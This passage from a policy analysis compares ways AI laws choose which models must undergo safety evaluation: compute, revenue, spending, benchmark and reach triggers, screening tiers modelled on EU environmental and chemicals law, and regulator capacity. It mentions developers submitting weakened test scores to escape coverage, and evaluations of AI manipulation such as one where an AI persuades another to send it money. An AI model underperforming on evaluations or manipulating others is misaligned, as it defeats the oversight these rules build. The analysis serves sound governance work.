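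At $2 per chip-hour, Foxglove's training run cost about $208 million and Teasel's about $167 million.

| Trigger | Foxglove | Teasel |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million, with no compute condition | Covered | Exempt |
| The two-tier rule in California, New York and Illinois | Full duties | Light duties only |
| New York's original rule, with over $100 million spent on frontier training | Full duties | Full duties |
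| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule, at $1 billion a year | Covered | Exempt |
| The same rule at $200 million a year | Covered | Covered |

If the aim is to find dangerous models, the revenue trigger misclassifies both companies, and so does the spending trigger at $1 billion. A lower spending threshold corrects the more serious mistake by covering Teasel. New York's original rule would also have covered Teasel, so the amendments exempted the kind of company that a revenue trigger misses.

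Lowering the revenue threshold would help much less. It would have to be below $30 million to cover Teasel, and at that level it would exempt so few of the companies able to pay for a 10^26 run that the legislature might as well drop it.

Suppose Teasel finds a better training method and needs only 6 × 10^25 operations. It then has no duties under any of the state laws, or under New York's original rule. The $200 million spending trigger still covers it, because Teasel's experiments and salaries count as well as its final training run. The best argument for measuring a company's whole research budget is that a laboratory that saves on compute usually does so by spending on research. But if Teasel could build the same model for $50 million in total, none of the triggers in the table would cover it.

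### What size measures

The revenue line in SB 53 is meant to identify companies that can afford the duties. The law directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition of a large frontier developer accurate so that it applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". Spending is a slightly better indicator of danger than revenue, because paying for chips and researchers makes models more capable. Revenue mostly reflects products a company has already sold, which in Foxglove's case include many groceries.

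Lawmakers can fairly consider ability to pay, but at today's prices it is a weak reason to exempt Teasel. A $5 million evaluation would cost 3% of what Teasel paid for its final training run. The case for an exemption gets stronger as computing becomes cheaper. If the same run cost a tenth as much, the evaluation would add 30%, and a small company might reasonably say that it couldn't afford both. But many more small companies could then build such a model, so exempting them all would also be more dangerous. It would be better to use revenue to decide who pays for the evaluation, or how much paperwork goes with it, and to base the testing requirement itself on something else.

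## Which combination of triggers breaks the circle?

The most reliable combination is two compute thresholds and a benchmark score. Developers whose models exceed the lower threshold, which they know in advance, must run a cheap screening test. A high score on that test, or compute above the second, much higher threshold, triggers a full evaluation. The regulator also needs the power and staff to test models itself, because some developers will want a low score. Even then, a specialised model that takes little compute can go untested unless somebody notices it.

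### The five triggers compared

No trigger does well on all four criteria: developers should be able to tell whether it applies before the assessment, outsiders should be able to check it, evading it should require giving something up, and it should track risk.

| Trigger | Known before the assessment? | Can an outsider check it? | Costly to evade? | Does it track risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Good. The developer plans it months ahead. | Fair. Cloud bills and test scores help, but the developer holds most of the records. | Fair. A smaller run usually makes a weaker model, but some work can go uncounted. | Fair. It follows general ability loosely and misses efficient or specialised models. |
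| Benchmark score | Poor. Somebody has to test the finished model. | Good. Anyone with access to the model can rerun the test. | Poor. A developer can test with few tools and little time. | Fair to good. It measures ability directly, but general tests miss specialised dangers. |
| Reach | Fair. It takes no test, but a new service has no users before release. | Poor. Only the companies can count their users. | Fair. Losing users is expensive, but dividing them between models is cheaper. | Good for harms from everyday use, poor for dangerous capabilities. |
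| Revenue | Good. Last year's accounts show it. | Good. Auditors check most large companies' accounts. | Good. Few companies would give up sales, and affiliate rules catch simple spin-offs. | Poor. It mostly reflects products already sold. |
| Research spending | Good. The developer sets the budget. | Fair. Published accounts don't separate frontier research from other work. | Fair. A developer can assign shared costs to something else. | Fair. Money buys chips and researchers, but a cheap model can be dangerous too. |

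Koessler and colleagues address the weakness of benchmark scores by using compute as the first filter. Capability later triggers further safety measures, which may include a pause. The developer has already had to test the model by then, so a capability threshold is not circular at that stage.

A legislature that uses two triggers also has to decide how to join them. If a model must meet both, the law covers fewer models than either trigger would alone. California's heavier duties work this way, which is why they exempt Teasel, the small laboratory with a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. If meeting either trigger is enough, the law covers more models, including more harmless ones.

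### How environmental and chemical law choose who must test

Environmental law had to solve a similar problem. The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which replaced a directive from 1985, requires an environmental impact assessment before the authorities approve a project that is likely to have significant effects. On its own, that rule would be circular, because people learn what the effects will be from the assessment.

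The directive avoids this problem with two lists. Projects in Annex I always need an assessment. Many are listed only above a certain size, such as airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres and farms with more than 3,000 places for pigs over 30 kilograms. A farmer knows how many pigs a building will hold before construction starts. Annex II lists types of project that do serious harm only in some cases, such as smaller pig farms, wind farms and ski lifts. Member states can examine these one by one, set thresholds for them, or both. *EIA rulings*, a digest of EU court judgments, calls this step screening.

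When an authority examines a project individually, it relies mostly on documents. The developer describes the project, its surroundings and its likely effects, as far as the developer has information about them. The authority normally has 90 days to decide, and it must publish its main reasons whether or not it requires an assessment. So a developer doesn't have to pay for a full assessment to learn whether one is required.

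Member states can also set two thresholds for Annex II projects. Projects below the lower threshold need neither screening nor an assessment, those above the upper one automatically need an assessment, and only those in between go through screening. AI law could copy this almost directly, with a low and a higher compute threshold. The duty to publish reasons would also be useful, because outside researchers could challenge an exemption with their own test results.

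Screening on paper would work less well for AI. An engineer can estimate an airport's noise from the plans, but nobody can reliably predict from a model's design what it will be able to do, so screening a model requires testing it. A more serious difference is that building an airport requires permission, so an authority sees every proposal and can ask about its effects. Developers need no permit to train a general-purpose model or to release it in the EU, so the regulator may not know about a model if its developer files nothing.

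Builders can also try to stay under a size limit by dividing a project. A farmer who wants 5,800 pigs could apply for two farms of 2,900. Project splitting comes up in court, and a later digest, *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), has a section on it. The directive requires authorities to consider the size of the whole project and its effects together with those of other projects. A compute rule needs a similar requirement for developers that train several models separately and then join them.

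It would be a mistake for AI rules to copy the exception for experimental projects, because the experimental model inside a laboratory may be the most capable one in existence. Under that exception, a project that would normally be in Annex I needs only screening if its main purpose is to develop and test new methods and it runs for no more than two years.

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, uses quantity as its trigger instead of a list. *Article 12* (reachonline.eu) requires a company that makes or imports at least 1 tonne of a substance a year to file basic data on the substance's properties. At 10 tonnes, the company must add a second set of data. At 100 tonnes, it must also propose further tests, and at 1,000 tonnes it must propose more. When the company reaches the next threshold, it must immediately tell the European Chemicals Agency what additional information it will need.

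The lowest band includes a screening step. According to reachonline.eu's *Annex VII*, companies have to file only physical and chemical data for some older substances, unless those substances meet criteria that point to a likely hazard. A company must also file any other relevant information it has, so it can't withhold a bad result just because the test wasn't required.

REACH would not excuse Larkspur, the imaginary developer that hadn't tested its model, for having no results. The quantity of a substance alone obliges a company to produce the minimum data, whatever the company believes about the substance. An AI law could use compute in the same way. For example, it could require a few standard benchmarks above 10^23 operations, short tests of hacking and biology above 10^24, and a full evaluation above 10^25. REACH's rule that companies propose the most expensive tests before running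 them is also worth copying, because the regulator could then insist on good tools and enough computing time before there are results to dispute.

But tonnage mainly measures how much of a substance people may be exposed to, not how toxic it is, so it is more like the number of users than like compute. A company that makes 900 kilograms of something very toxic is below the lowest threshold, so other laws have to control the worst poisons by name. Small AI tools that can design such poisons would need separate rules for the same reason. The thresholds also apply to each company separately, so two importers that each bring in 9 tonnes both stay in the lowest band, although 18 tonnes reach the market.

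### Four designs for AI

Lawmakers have four main ways to arrange these steps.

| Design | Who acts first? | Who has to prove what? | Which models slip through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line, notification, full evaluation | The developer, before training | If there is a dispute, the regulator must show that the run passed the line | Every dangerous model below the line |
| Compute line with rebuttal | The developer, before training | The developer must show that its model is ordinary | The same ones, and strong models with convincing but wrong evidence |
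| Screening test above a low compute floor | The developer, when the model is finished | The developer must produce a valid low score | Models below the floor, specialised models and false low scores |
| Designation by a regulator that can test any model | The regulator, when it has a reason to look | The regulator must show that the model qualifies | Models that nobody suspects or that the regulator has no time to test |

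Under a simple compute threshold, the developer notifies the regulator before training and runs the full evaluation afterwards. This trigger isn't circular, but it misses Larkspur's model, which took only 8 × 10^24 operations to train and is as good as the leading models.

Letting developers rebut coverage, as the EU does, can remove models from coverage but never add one, so at any given compute threshold this design misses at least as many dangerous models as a plain compute rule. But it makes a lower threshold tolerable. If the threshold were 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the law would cover Larkspur's model, and developers of weaker models trained with the same amount of compute could be exempted by proving that their models are weak.

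A screening duty changes the fourth step of the circle, the one that lets a developer wait until the law covers its model. Every developer above a low floor, such as 10^23 operations, has to test its finished model, and only a valid low score brings a temporary exemption. If Larkspur runs the test honestly, it learns that its model matches the leaders. (Research spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan propose as a trigger, could also decide who takes the test. It would bring in small models from large laboratories.)

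With designation, the regulator notices a model, asks for information and tests the model if the answers are inadequate. If the model qualifies, the regulator places it in the covered class, and the developer must then evaluate it fully. Depending on how the law is written, designation can cover a dangerous model of any size, including a small tool for designing toxins. But the regulator must be able to test a model before classifying it, as the EU's AI Office can. Otherwise the circularity shifts from the developer to the regulator, which can't run the tests it needs to classify a model until it has classified it.

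### A hundred models

Suppose a law combines compute with a screening test. In this invented example, 100 models are above the low floor, and 10 of them are dangerous. The higher compute line covers 5 of the dangerous models and 20 of the 90 harmless ones. The screening test gives a high score to 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, whatever their size, and a full evaluation is always correct.

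| Rule | Screening tests | Full evaluations | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate every model above the compute line | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Evaluate models above the line only if they also score high | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| Screen all 100 and evaluate the high scorers | 100 | 17 | 2 |
| Evaluate every model above the line, and screen the rest | 75 | 36 | 1 |

The 36 evaluations in the last row cover the 25 models above the compute line, 4 of the 5 dangerous models below it, and 7 of the 70 harmless models below it. The second row uses the same compute line and the same test, but a model has to meet both triggers to be evaluated. That cuts the number of evaluations to 6 but misses one more dangerous model than the compute line does alone.

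If a full evaluation costs $5 million, as Larkspur has it, and a screening test costs about $6,000, the limit in the JRC benchmark study, then evaluating only the 25 models above the compute line would cost $125 million and find 5 dangerous models. Screening the other 75 and fully evaluating the 11 flagged would add about $55 million and find 4 more. Evaluating all 100 models would find every dangerous one but cost $500 million.

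Screening everyone without a compute line needs only 17 evaluations and misses 2 dangerous models, but it depends heavily on honest scores. If developers weaken their results so that the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, screening alone misses 6, which is worse than the compute line alone. The combined rule then misses 3, because a low score can't exempt the 5 dangerous models above the line. This is the best argument for keeping the compute line even when a fairly good test is available.

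The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that the test works as well below the line as above it. Small dangerous models are more likely than large ones to be specialized and to do badly on general benchmarks. If 3 of the 5 dangerous models below the line are specialized in this way and the test never detects them, even the combined rule misses at least 3. Improving the general test wouldn't help. The law would need tests for particular dangers, or a regulator that looks for such models.

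### Two proposals that start from capability

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual trigger" that adds tests for particular dangers to capability benchmarks. Like the benchmark study, it is outside advice to the Joint Research Centre. The added tests, called safety benchmarks, measure whether a model behaves harmfully, for instance by helping with an illegal request. In one such test, OpenAI's MakeMePay, an AI tries to persuade another AI to send it money.

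All general-purpose models would go through a cheap first tier of general benchmarks and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, possibly with simulated users. A model with a low general score and no warning signs would normally be exempt from further testing. The rest would go on to more rigorous tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as would models for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, whatever their general score. An expert group would set the thresholds, and Vanschoren would probably have the authorities update the safety benchmarks every six months.

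Making the first tier compulsory by law would break the circle for most models, because providers would have to test their models regardless of what they believed about them. The study doesn't settle who would run those tests, and the AI Act doesn't clearly require providers to do so. For biology, the proposal moves the circle to the second tier. Vanschoren warns that a general reasoning test might not reveal a model's ability to produce dangerous biological information, yet a low general score would usually excuse a model from the biology test, unless its provider had designed it for a sensitive field. Adding a short set of biology and hacking questions to the first tier would close much of this gap.

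It also matters whether a model must trigger both kinds of benchmark or only one. Vanschoren recommends a "combination" of the two, but he wants safety benchmarks to catch models that aren't among the most capable, which works only if triggering one kind is enough. As the 100-model example shows, requiring both would reduce the cost but miss more dangerous models.

Safety benchmarks are better for adding models to the covered class than for exempting them. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, which is a real improvement and produces a good score. But the model may still have the dangerous knowledge, and someone who obtains its weights may be able to remove the refusals. The tests are also uneven. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity benchmarks fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. He cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations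 and notes that many such tests are very narrow or use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, published Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* in 2026. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models and develops standards, write the legal definition of a frontier model. CAISI would consult industry, base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks, and update it regularly.

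Maldonado's criticism of the American compute threshold is persuasive. When President Biden's order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no model had reached it. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, and Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A rule meant for a few exceptional models would then cover hundreds, while smaller models that had acquired a large model's abilities could remain exempt.

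But a better definition doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to test, so the proposal alone moves the circularity from the statute to CAISI's rules. Maldonado cites the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities as a precedent, but the EU's circularity begins with that definition. As with the optional capability test that industry proposed for the EU, developers of large but mediocre models would gladly run the tests, while developers of small but excellent ones could choose not to.

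CAISI could avoid this by testing models itself and publishing a list of those that meet the definition, which would be a form of designation. Alternatively, it could adapt the method that Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest for modified models, and test a sample to find which simple facts, such as compute, the type of training data or a score on a short test, predict the dangerous capabilities. The second option would be less work for CAISI's staff, but Congress would still have to require the short test.

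### How many models can a regulator test?

When the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Other reports from that summer put the number between 35 and 38. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on reporting by Politico, says the unit also had trouble hiring and had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

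The AI Office may get more staff. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) says the office is already adding 38 people, but Soares reports that the Commission has only proposed these posts and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 went to the evaluation unit, it would have 74 people. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* says over 150 are probably needed, and attributes slow recruitment largely to salaries that can't compete with the industry's.

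These numbers matter more for some designs than for others. Suppose a full evaluation takes four of the regulator's staff three months, or one person-year. Evaluating the 36 models in the last row of the table would occupy the whole unit for a year. If developers run the evaluations and the regulator spends four person-weeks checking each, the same 36 models take about three person-years. Screening is also manageable. If each benchmark takes three working days, the limit in the JRC benchmark study, running six benchmarks on 75 models would take six people about a year. Rechecking a third of the models would take two people about a year.

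A small regulator should therefore leave most of the testing to developers and use its time for spot checks and for models that nobody else will test. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) support a similar division of work in *From Principles to Rules*. They think regulators have limited expertise and information, and are better at judging whether a company's safety practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They also want governments to build up expertise urgently, because close supervision is impossible without it.

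Designation is also harder when staff are scarce, because the regulator must choose what to examine. In Dagens PS, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns the Commission against basing its priorities on headlines and devoting all its resources to cybersecurity and loss of control. A regulator could reduce this bias by picking some models at random from those above the compute floor. If it tested 10 of the 75 models below the line each year, a developer with a false low score would have about a 13% chance of being retested. That isn't enough to deter Larkspur, which on the earlier figures would stay honest only if the chance of discovery were above 20%. Fifteen tests a year would just reach 20%, if every retest exposed the deception.

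### Testing by consent

The British government's AI Security Institute tests models without a coverage trigger. It does so by agreement with developers, often before release, and no British law obliges them to take part. Because there is no duty, nobody has to decide whom it covers. The institute can ask to test a model because of a rumour, an unusual design or curiosity.

A developer can also refuse testing, or agree to test one model and withhold another. Schuett and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on voluntary measures. Competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety, and other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong, possibly more than the developer could pay for. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, as Koessler and colleagues record, but each company can choose its own thresholds.

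Large, well-known developers are probably also the most likely to consent, and a compute line would cover them anyway. If the developers of the 25 largest models in the example all consented and no other developers did, the institute could find the same 5 dangerous models as it would under the compute line, and would miss the same 5. The institute doesn't need consent to test open-weight models, because it can download them.

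Voluntary testing could become harder to arrange if Britain adopted a law with a capability trigger. At present, a developer that gets a bad result receives advice and perhaps suffers embarrassment. Under such a law, the result would also be evidence that the developer owes a full evaluation, so a developer in Larkspur's position would have a new reason to decline voluntary testing. A compulsory screening test would largely remove that reason, because the developer would find out whether its model met the trigger even if it refused the institute.
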